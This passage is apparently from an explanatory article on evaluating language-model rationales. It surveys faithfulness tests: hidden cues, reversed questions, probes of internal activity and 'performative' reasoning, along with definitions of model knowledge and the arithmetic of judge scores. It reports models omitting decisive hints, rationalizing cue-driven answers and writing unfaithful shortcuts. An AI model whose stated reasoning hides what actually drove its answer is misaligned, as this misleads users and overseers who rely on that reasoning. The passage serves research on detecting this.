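Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the other changes, including the false ones. The paraphrases kept the content but removed many expressions of doubt. The models carried on in this more confident style, expressing doubt in about 8% of sentences after a paraphrase, compared with about 15% normally. Most models also wrote much less. They evidently treated the original and the paraphrase differently, although a reader would probably consider them the same argument.

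These results are limited evidence about harder problems. Every model had already solved every problem, so a model that lost track of the steps had a good chance of recovering. The written steps may matter more on problems at the edge of a model's ability.

### Cues that the rationale doesn't mention

For the coin problem, a cue might be "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is 1/4." If a model answers 3/8 without the cue and 1/4 with it, the cue almost certainly caused the change. A faithful rationale would include the professor's opinion as a reason.

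Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test with three small models on three sets of questions. When the cue changed the answer, at least 80% of the rationales failed to mention it. Almost none mentioned it when the cue was metadata or black squares next to the suggested answer.

However, the result depends a great deal on what counts as a mention. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer of one of 12 open models, and classified the same rationales in three ways. These are the shares that each method considered faithful:

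| Method | All cases | Hints of the sycophancy type, such as an expert's opinion | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 74.4% | 96.8% | 91.6% |
| Set phrases, then three LLM judges for the rest | 82.6% | 97.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 69.7% | 53.9% | 74.8% |

Young also quotes an earlier figure of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), although that test used a different prompt and version of the model. The models' ranking also depended on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the phrases and three judges, but seventh with Claude.

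Young's explanation is that a phrase search detects whether the rationale mentions the hint, while Claude had to decide whether the rationale treats the hint as a reason for the answer. A model could write that the professor favors 1/4 and then argue for 1/4 as if it had reached it independently. The phrase search would count this rationale as faithful, but a strict judge would not. Since the hint had changed the answer in all these cases, the strict standard seems closer to what "faithful" means. But Claude's verdicts are still one model's reading, with the same risks as any other LLM judge's.

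Zaman and Srivastava question whether leaving out a cue makes a rationale unfaithful. A language model's computation involves so many small operations that any explanation in words has to leave most of them out. They argue that a rationale can be incomplete without misrepresenting the part it describes.

They support this with three findings. First, many rationales that failed the cue test passed the unlearning test. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of those they could check contained a step whose removal from the model's knowledge changed its answer. Second, models were more likely to mention the cue at least once if they got more attempts. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the professor. Third, a cue could affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning didn't mention it.

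The result for 16 attempts doesn't show that any single rationale is likely to mention the cue. If each attempt has the same chance p of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, which reaches 90% when p is about 13%. A user normally sees one rationale, and at that rate it would leave out the professor about 87% of the time. More attempts made little difference for the metadata and black squares.

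The third finding shows that the written reasoning affected the answer, but not that it disclosed what else did. A model that builds an argument for 1/4 because a professor suggested 1/4, and then follows that argument, is using its written reasoning but also rationalizing. Zaman and Srivastava are right that one missing cue doesn't make a whole rationale worthless. But if the cue decided the answer, leaving it out is a serious omission, and "incomplete" seems too mild a description.

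### Reversed questions

Critics of cue tests can object that the hints are artificial. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) avoided hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* by asking ordinary factual questions in both directions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. One answer must be yes and the other no. They wrote 4,834 pairs and got ten responses to each question from 15 leading models of the time.

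A wrong answer can be a simple factual mistake, so a pair of questions counted as unfaithful only under strict conditions. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to that type of question also had to lean toward yes or no overall, and it had to do worse on the version whose correct answer went against that lean.

GPT-4o mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. Models that reason at length before answering had much lower rates: 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. All of these models are now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

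In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 responses and correctly explained that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. The right answer to the reverse question is yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 responses, arguing that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents.

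The first rationale is correct and convincing, and most judges would presumably give it a high score. We only learn from the second question that the model doesn't apply the hemisphere rule consistently. Even then, we can't be sure which rationale is unfaithful. The model might have really used the hemispheres for the first question and defaulted to no for the second.

Another possibility is that the wording of a question affects which facts a model recalls. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the typical model changed its facts but not its type of argument, for instance by giving the same film two different release dates. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that models select facts to fit an answer, but unreliable recall could explain at least some of these cases. It can't explain the 18% or so of pairs in which only the type of argument changed. The researchers also found signs of the yes-or-no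 bias in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

The very low rates also need careful interpretation, because a model can avoid contradicting itself by declining to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no clear answer at least once for 27% of the questions with the short thinking budget and for 6.5% with a much larger one, and the larger budget led to slightly more unfaithful pairs. A model that answers every pair consistently may still have reached its answers in a way that its rationales don't describe, so Arcuschin and colleagues treat consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

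They also looked at right answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem is to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for a, b and c with n = 2, and they didn't satisfy the equation. It then claimed that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upward, and correctly answered that only n = 1 works. In a separate chat, the same model recognized the step as invalid.

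Arcuschin and colleagues call such steps unfaithful shortcuts. The evidence for unfaithfulness is weaker here than with the reversed questions, because a process error isn't the same as a false report. If the model did jump from one failed example to a general conclusion, the rationale is a fairly accurate record of bad reasoning, apart from the claim about careful examination. The model's ability to spot the error later doesn't prove the rationale unfaithful either, since people also make mistakes that they would notice in someone else's work.

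### Whether models compute the answer as they write

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) provides some of the best evidence that written reasoning can reflect real computation. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues gave models small arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read values from the models' internal activity. If a probe can find the final answer before the model starts writing, the model may have solved the problem in advance.

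Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing its reasoning, a probe could identify the value of A only 18% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing, since the values were single digits. For B, which takes one step instead of two, the figure was about 50%. Once the model was writing, the probes identified both values at least 97% of the time, usually just before the number appeared in the text.

Kudo and colleagues then replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity recorded during a different problem. Doing this for the written reasoning, especially the most recent relevant step, often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, while doing it for the problem statement hardly changed the answer. The model was therefore using its written steps, not an answer it had stored earlier.

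This is strong evidence about a narrow task. Worked examples showed the models exactly what to write, and the format left little room to omit anything. Even so, when Llama 3.2 3B made a mistake, a probe often found the correct value at an earlier point, so the model's internal activity and its text did not always match.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, are much more skeptical about what a reader can learn from the text. They compare a language model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds, in a room with a whiteboard. The person can add one word before each reset and has to rely on the board to make progress. The words on the board are essential to the solution, but much of the thinking never gets written down, and the person might write in a private code.

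They make the same point with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from the earlier ones, so it needs the first five to get 42. But the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 doesn't explain how the program got 42, because it leaves out the formula. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 when it reads them back. The list would then mislead a reader, but the program could still use it just as well.

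This example shows that an answer can depend on a text that doesn't explain it, but not how often this happens with language models. Levy and colleagues state that written reasoning is not a faithful explanation, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support. In Kudo and colleagues' task, the written intermediate values seem to mean what a reader would take them to mean.

Task difficulty probably accounts for part of the disagreement. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a probe of a model's internal activity to identify its final answer at each stage of its reasoning, and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, do the same from the reasoning text so far. They then calculated how differently the two accuracies rose as the reasoning went on. A value near 0 means that they rose together, so the text kept pace with the model's internal progress.

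For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, where most questions mainly require recall, but 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. On the easier set, the probe could often identify the final answer almost immediately, while the text continued as if the question were still open. GPT-OSS-120B showed a smaller contrast, 0.435 against 0.227, so even on hard questions the text can continue this way after the probe can identify the answer. On the same questions, larger models' answers were easier to identify early, probably because those models already knew more of them.

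Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model has decided on its answer early. Long reasoning was not always performative, even for the same model. Backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in responses where the probe also found large shifts in the model's confidence, which suggests that they usually reflected real uncertainty.

These results fit with those of Kudo and colleagues, whose problems required several steps that the models couldn't do in advance. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other work with a similar conclusion, that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. A capable model has probably seen the easy coin problem many times and could answer 3/8 without any written steps. A good rationale for an unfamiliar Olympiad problem is more likely to reflect how the model solved it, although a model may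 have memorized a famous one.

Whether the rationale comes before or after the answer also matters. An explanation that follows the answer could still be accurate if the model has some access to how it produced the answer, but cutting or altering the explanation can't test this, because the answer has already been written. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) points out that reasoning tends to become anchored to the answer when the model has it in advance. A chain of thought on an easy question may be similar, because the answer may effectively be settled before the model writes any reasoning.

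### Why faithfulness tests can disagree

A rationale can pass one test and fail another because the tests measure different things. Suppose a cue leads a model to answer 1/4, and the model writes a long argument for 1/4 without mentioning the cue. If cutting the argument changes the answer, the rationale passes the cutting test but fails the cue test. The results are reversed when a model would answer 3/8 without writing anything out but still gives a correct count, because cutting the count doesn't change the answer and there is no cue to omit.

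*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found a similar split. When models had a strong initial belief, they mostly gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, but their reasoning was more likely to be unfaithful when that belief was weak. How much a model relies on its reasoning is therefore a poor measure of whether the reasoning is faithful.

Sun and colleagues studied the disagreement by training three small models to do better on one test and then checking the others, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. When they trained for one of the four tests that alter the text (cutting, filler, mistakes and paraphrasing), results on another of the four improved in 96 of 144 comparisons. About half would improve by chance if the tests were unrelated, so the tests have something in common, but not much.

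The conflict arises partly because a model does well on the mistake test by changing its answer when the text changes, and on the paraphrase test by keeping the same answer. Greater sensitivity to every detail of the text would improve its score on the mistake test and lower its score on the paraphrase test.

Training for the unlearning test carried over more reliably and improved results on the text-based tests in 47 of 55 comparisons, so Sun and colleagues recommend the unlearning test as a training target. But this test also has a limitation, because it covers only knowledge that appears in the rationale. If a model relied on a professor's hint and didn't write that down, there would be no step about the hint to unlearn.

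It is also hard to tell which test is right, because nobody can look up how a model reached its answer. Researchers can, however, construct cases where they know part of the truth. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) adds undisclosed guidance to problems and reports that its new faithfulness scores responded largely as expected. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such ground truth depends on the task and on how researchers construct it, so a test that works on constructed cases may not work elsewhere. It recommends using several tests together and not treating them as interchangeable.

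Jacovi and Goldberg anticipated some of this in 2020. They argued that every explanation simplifies, so researchers can always find a case where it fails, and proving once more that a method isn't perfectly faithful achieves little. They wanted measures of how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Such measures can reveal differences like the one between recall questions and graduate science questions.

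An evaluator who can't see inside a model can still test whether it follows the method in its rationale. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a test in which researchers change the factors presented as decisive in the model's reasoning. They then check whether the model's behavior changes as the reasoning implies.

For the coin problem, the evaluator could change three tosses to four, where the correct count gives 6/16 and the fluke's method gives 4/16. If a model wrote out the textbook count for three tosses but repeatedly answers 4/16 for four, it probably didn't use that count to get 3/8. The test also works for rationales that a model writes after its answer. An answer of 6/16 is weaker evidence, since a model that remembered 3/8 might still count properly when it has no answer to remember.

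## What a score shows about whether the model knows the answer

A model that has memorized 3/8 will get the coin problem right every time, even if it can't solve the same problem for four tosses. Whether that counts as knowing the answer depends on the definition of "knows", so an evaluator has to choose one before treating a rationale score as evidence of knowledge.

### Three meanings of "knows"

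In the simplest sense, a model knows the answer if it reliably gives the right one. For *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote two versions of a question in each direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They count a model as knowing a fact if it gets each of the four questions right more than half the time, so a model that can name the club but not the band doesn't count as knowing it.

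A stricter meaning also requires the model to justify the answer. This is close to the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapt this and four other definitions from philosophy to language models. They count either valid reasoning or a clear statement of the fact in the training data as justification. A rationale score is most relevant to this meaning, because the judge grades a justification.

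In the loosest sense, a model knows the answer if it holds the information internally, whether or not that information appears in its output. A rationale score can't measure this, since a judge sees only the output.

Fierro and colleagues show how much the definition of knowledge matters by asking Llama 3 8B about platypuses. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and mammals don't, which together imply that a platypus isn't a mammal. It therefore doesn't know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires consistent beliefs, but it does under the justified-true-belief definition, because its step-by-step explanation was correct. The first conclusion seems harsh, since plenty of people who know about platypuses would answer "no" to "Do mammals lay eggs?", meaning that mammals generally don't.

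Experts disagree too. Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, whether language models know things now. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. The belief part of the definition is also hard to apply to a model. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant evidence lowered models' confidence in their answers, although it shouldn't affect a rational believer's.

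### Justified but lucky

The definitions that require justification exclude plain guesses but still allow some kinds of luck. In a well-known type of counterexample, named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, John sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that the field has a sheep in it. The animal is a dog, but a sheep is standing out of sight elsewhere in the field. John's belief is true and he has a good reason for it, yet most people would hesitate to say that he knew.

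The philosopher Linda Zagzebski describes a case in which two errors cancel out. A judge follows every proper procedure and convicts the wrong man on fabricated evidence. But someone has secretly swapped the accused with the real killer, so the judge sentences the right person. Advani's example of 15% of 80 has the same structure.

Zagzebski's solution is to require that a person reach the truth because of an intellectual virtue, such as careful reasoning that aims at the truth. In the survey, this was the most popular definition among philosophers, and it tied for first among computer scientists. The definition is difficult to test in a language model because the evaluator has to show that the good reasoning produced the answer. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, calls the link between an explanation and what it supports a "basing relation".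 A judge can confirm that a rationale would justify the answer, but finding out whether the model based its answer on that rationale takes a faithfulness test that changes the reasoning or the question.

### Information that a model holds but doesn't state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculate:

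K = pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher / all pairs

K can be calculated externally or internally. External methods rank answers using the probabilities the model gives to pieces of text, including the probability that it says "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. The internal method uses a probe of the model's internal activity. If the internal K is clearly higher than every external one, the model has what the paper calls hidden knowledge.

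One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The model's probability of writing each answer ranked three of the pairs correctly, its probability of saying "True" ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

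Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, internal K averaged 40% higher than the best external K. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For about 7% of questions, the probe ranked a correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who concluded from those attempts that the model lacked the information would probably have been wrong.

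Whether this is knowledge is debatable, since a person who can pick the right name from a list but never recall it at best partly knows the fact. The researchers also had to train the probe and add the missing answer to the list themselves.

Calderon and colleagues offer a less mysterious interpretation: models often store a fact but can recall it only in some contexts. They test whether a fact is stored by showing the model the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the fact appears. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25% to 33% of the facts without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. The right cue might recover others. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests this by giving the model only the first piece of the answer and comparing the result with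 what happens when the first piece is misleading.

A wrong answer with a poor rationale is good evidence that the model couldn't produce the answer under the test conditions, but much weaker evidence that it lacks the information. Those conditions include the evaluation's format. A model that writes its rationale first may recall facts it would miss if it had to answer immediately.

### Rival explanations for each combination

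Each combination of answer and score has several possible explanations, and in every case some of them involve a model that knows the answer:

| Answer and score | The model may know the answer | The model may not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right, high score | It worked out the answer, or remembered it and can justify it | It guessed, then wrote a convincing argument for its guess; the judge missed an error |
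| Right, low score | It used a valid alternative method; it remembers the answer but explains it badly; the gold rationale is wrong; the judge made a mistake | It guessed; it used a shortcut that happens to work here |
| Wrong, high score | It made a slip; the answer key is wrong; the grader didn't recognize an equivalent answer | The rationale is convincing but wrong |
| Wrong, low score | It holds the information but couldn't recall it; the answer key and the gold rationale are both wrong | It has neither the fact nor the method |

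A right answer with a low score has more possible explanations than any other combination of answer and score. One that is easy to overlook is that the model can recall the answer but can't explain it, as is common in people. Most people know that water is H₂O but couldn't describe an experiment that shows it. If a benchmark mixes factual questions with problems to solve, a low score on a factual question may be very weak evidence about whether the model knows the fact.

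A model can also act successfully while misunderstanding why its actions work. Chacón Sartori had language models adjust the settings of a compiler, which translates program code for a machine, and the settings used to train another model. In one of these tasks, where the models could observe little of what determined the result, their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations. In the other, where the causes were easier to observe, their explanations succeeded 30 points more often than their actions. The combined 61-point swing has a 95% interval from 33 to 91, but with only two tasks, observability may not be the reason for it. The results do show that action and explanation can fail separately in the same kind of system.

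If an answer is marked wrong but its explanation scores high, the benchmark may be at fault. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists trace the source of 308 apparent errors on six benchmarks. They attributed 194 to a faulty question or reference solution, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. In one case, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the grader gave it no credit because the reference solution had the same value written as √6P/18.

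These proportions don't apply to wrong answers in general. For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues audited only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol was marked wrong. This leaves out occasional slips, and a strong model whose answers are repeatedly marked wrong on a question is quite likely to be right. A weaker model would make many more real errors.

Some of the remaining errors were unusual slips. One question asked for the sum of three symmetry factors, which are numbers attached to diagrams in particle physics. The model correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128, but instead of adding them to get 192, it added their reciprocals and answered about 0.09. It did this in all four attempts, so it had probably misread the question. A physicist would say it knew how to find the factors, although it got no credit for the answer.

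If the answer key is wrong and the gold rationale argues for the same wrong answer, a correct rationale will get a low alignment score but may still get a high quality score. An evaluator with both scores could therefore look for faulty keys by first checking answers marked wrong whose rationales scored high on quality and low on alignment. Some of these rationales will be fluent but mistaken, and the judge will have scored their quality too high.

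### How much a score changes the probability

Suppose a model has given 200 right answers. It knew 150 of them, or 75%, and got the other 50 by luck. Suppose also that the judge gives a 4 or 5 to the rationales for 80% of the known answers and 30% of the lucky ones. These three rates are hypothetical.

| Score | Known answers | Lucky answers | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 120 | 15 | 89% |
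| 1 to 3 | 30 | 35 | 46% |

Before seeing the score, an evaluator should assume a 75% chance that the model knew any given right answer. A high score raises that chance to 89%, and a low score lowers it only to 46%. The judge rarely gives known answers a low score, but known answers are three times as common as lucky ones, so they still make up nearly half of the low scores. An evaluator who treated every low-scoring right answer as a guess would be wrong about 30 of the 65.

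In general, let q be the share of right answers that the model knows, h the chance of a high score for a known answer, and l the chance of a high score for a lucky one. Then:

P(known | high score) = qh / (qh + (1 − q)l)

P(known | low score) = q(1 − h) / (q(1 − h) + (1 − q)(1 − l))

If the judge is worse at telling known answers from lucky ones, h and l move closer together and both probabilities approach the original 75%. These are the results for four judges, again with assumed rates:

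| Judge | High scores for known answers | High scores for lucky answers | Known, after a high score | Known, after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 10% | 97% | 14% |
| As in the example | 80% | 30% | 89% | 46% |
| Weak | 70% | 50% | 81% | 64% |
| Very weak | 70% | 65% | 76% | 72% |

The very weak judge's score is almost useless for telling whether the model knew a particular answer, even if the judge agrees well with experts on a mix of right and wrong answers.

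The starting probability matters as much as the judge. A model that knows only 20% of a set of four-option questions gets half of its right answers by luck, according to the lucky-guess formula. If the judge from the example gives one of those right answers a high score, there is a 73% chance that the model knew the answer, which is lower than the first model's 75% before anyone read its rationale.

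Scores can be more informative about a large set of answers than about a single one. If S is the share of right answers with a high score, then S = qh + (1 − q)l, so the evaluator can estimate the share that the model knows:

q = (S − l) / (h − l)

If the judge in the example gives 60% of right answers a 4 or 5 (S = 0.6), q is (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3), or 60%. An error of one percentage point in S changes that estimate by two points, or by 20 points with the very weak judge.

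Nobody can look up h and l, because nobody has a list of which right answers a model knows. An evaluator could approximate that list by testing the model further on a sample of its right answers, and then compare the judge's scores for the answers that passed with its scores for those that didn't.

### Asking again and changing the question

A model without the knowledge should be likely to fail such tests. Wang proposes a similar rule for claims that language models explain human decisions. Under this rule, researchers should rule out weaker systems that could produce the same result, then credit the model with only the strongest claim the evidence supports. A rationale score of 5 can't rule out one such system, a model that remembers the answer and adds a textbook justification.

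For a right answer with a low score, the main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Same question again | Same problem, new numbers | Expert reads the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | Answer varies | Mostly wrong | Finds no valid argument |
| Shortcut | Same answer | Usually wrong | Finds an invalid step |
| Remembered answer, poor explanation | Same answer | Right only if the model can also solve the problem | Finds gaps or errors |
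| Valid alternative method | Same answer | Right | Finds a valid argument that differs from the reference |
| Bad reference or judge's error | Same answer | Right | Finds the fault in the reference or the score |

Repeating the question takes little effort and can rule out most guesses. Suppose the questions have four options, the lucky answers in the example were pure guesses, and the model always repeats an answer it knows. In two more attempts, the model would get all 30 of the low-scoring known answers right both times, but only about 2 of the 35 lucky ones (35/16 ≈ 2.2). A low-scoring answer that the model got right both times would then have a 93% chance of being known. The evaluator should shuffle the options each time, because a model that always picks the third option when it is unsure would otherwise seem to know every answer in that position.

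Asking the model the same question repeatedly doesn't expose a shortcut such as the fluke in the coin problem, which gives 3/8 every time unless the number of tosses changes.

Rewording a question tests whether the model's answer depends on a particular phrase. Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble with reversed questions than with direct ones, but were no worse at picking out the right answer when given several options. A model that fails a reversed question may therefore still know the fact. A right answer to a multiple-choice question may also show only that the model can recognize the answer.

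Evaluators can also change the options. In one of their consistency tests, Mancoridis and Hitzig had a model rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then solve its own version. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. A low score could mean that the model had recognized a familiar option without being able to reject the others. It could also mean that the model left a correct option in when it rewrote the question, so it would be better to have a person write or check the new version.

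### Questions about the rationale

A model that understands its rationale should be able to answer questions about it. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2023) describes an early test of this, built from 943 questions in the style of graduate admission exams. Crowdworkers explained why each option was right or wrong, and the researchers turned these explanations into 3,003 multiple-choice subquestions.

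In one passage, Trisha says families are in decline and should return to traditional values, while Jerod says families are good enough as they are. The main question asks what they disagree about, and the answer is whether the family is adequate as it is. A subquestion asks why "no longer traditional" is the wrong answer, and the answer is that Trisha and Jerod agree on that point.

If a right answer to the main question came from understanding these reasons, models should do better on the subquestions after getting the main question right. They hardly did:

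| | All subquestions | Subquestions whose main question was answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 65.3% | 64.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| People | 82.6% | 82.9% |

The human figures also barely change, but people got 91.5% of the main questions right, so the two columns cover mostly the same subquestions. InstructGPT got only 71.8% right, which left much more room for a difference. (Its separate scores for right and wrong options rose by about one and four points, which is hard to square with a lower total, but any change was small.)

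The models were much better at explaining the right option than at rejecting the others. InstructGPT correctly answered 88.4% of subquestions about right options but 57.1% of those about wrong ones. To check whether the negative wording caused the gap, Kawabata and Sugawara removed the subquestion and had the model match each option directly to its reason. It correctly matched 89.7% of right options and 31.5% of wrong ones, where chance would be about 25%. This suggests the model had trouble with the reasons themselves.

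One weakness of the test is that InstructGPT did just as well on the subquestions without the passage if it had first seen examples of them. It must have been answering many of them by matching the wording of the question to an option, so its 65% may overstate how much it understood. All of these models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful, particularly for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can reject the wrong options as well as choose the right one.

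### Correct definitions and failed applications

A model can also explain a concept correctly and then fail to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They misclassified about 27% of examples, where guessing would get half wrong, and failed 40% of the time when asked to write or edit one. In one case, GPT-4o clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognized that they didn't rhyme.

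The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades that supposedly hid the absence of real buildings. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test a person with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. They use the term "keystone" for a set of questions that only someone who understands the concept correctly could answer. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, it may pass the keystone questions without understanding the concept.

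Scoring against a gold rationale also assumes that whoever writes out correct reasoning can apply it to similar problems. If a student finds the probability of exactly two heads in three coin tosses by listing HHT, HTH and THH and dividing three by eight, a teacher can reasonably infer that the student could handle four tosses. The inference is weaker for a language model, which has read many more worked solutions than any student and may be able to reproduce one but not adapt it.

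A model that fails to apply a concept may still understand it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something, and many people who can define a sonnet couldn't write a good one. GPT-4o may have understood the rhyme scheme but had trouble finding words that rhyme. To answer the objection that their tasks may be too hard, Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make. A comparison with people on the same tasks would have been stronger evidence.

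In another test, models wrote new questions, answered them and graded their own answers. Any disagreement between the answer and the grade counted as a failure of understanding, even when the answer was right and the grade was wrong. In one example, Claude was asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", then rejected that answer when grading it. This may be a gap in understanding, but it could also be one careless step in counting generations, and a single disagreement isn't enough to tell which.

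Application tests usefully supplement a rationale score because they can reveal what a model's explanation leaves out. In one of the physics problems from Ansari and colleagues, a projectile explodes in flight. All four of the model's attempts applied a correct principle about the center of mass to the places where the fragments land. That works only with an extra assumption, because the fragments can land at different times. An evaluator could ask the model whether the principle still applies if one fragment lands first, to test whether it also understands the principle's limits.

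### Consistent models can be consistently wrong

Passing every variation makes a lucky guess unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee that the model is right, because a model can apply the same wrong rule every time and still give perfectly consistent answers. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared ten models' scores on their consistency tests with how often those models repeated medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. After allowing for accuracy on medical exam questions, they found that the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes.

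The finding is about differences between only ten models. Within a single model, greater consistency on a concept did not reliably predict more mistakes with it. Much of the association also came from the test with incomplete reasoning. Mistakes about triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) often had similar gaps, because the advice was broadly right but left out a warning or a follow-up step. The safest variations for an evaluator are therefore those with an independently checked answer, such as the coin problem with four tosses.
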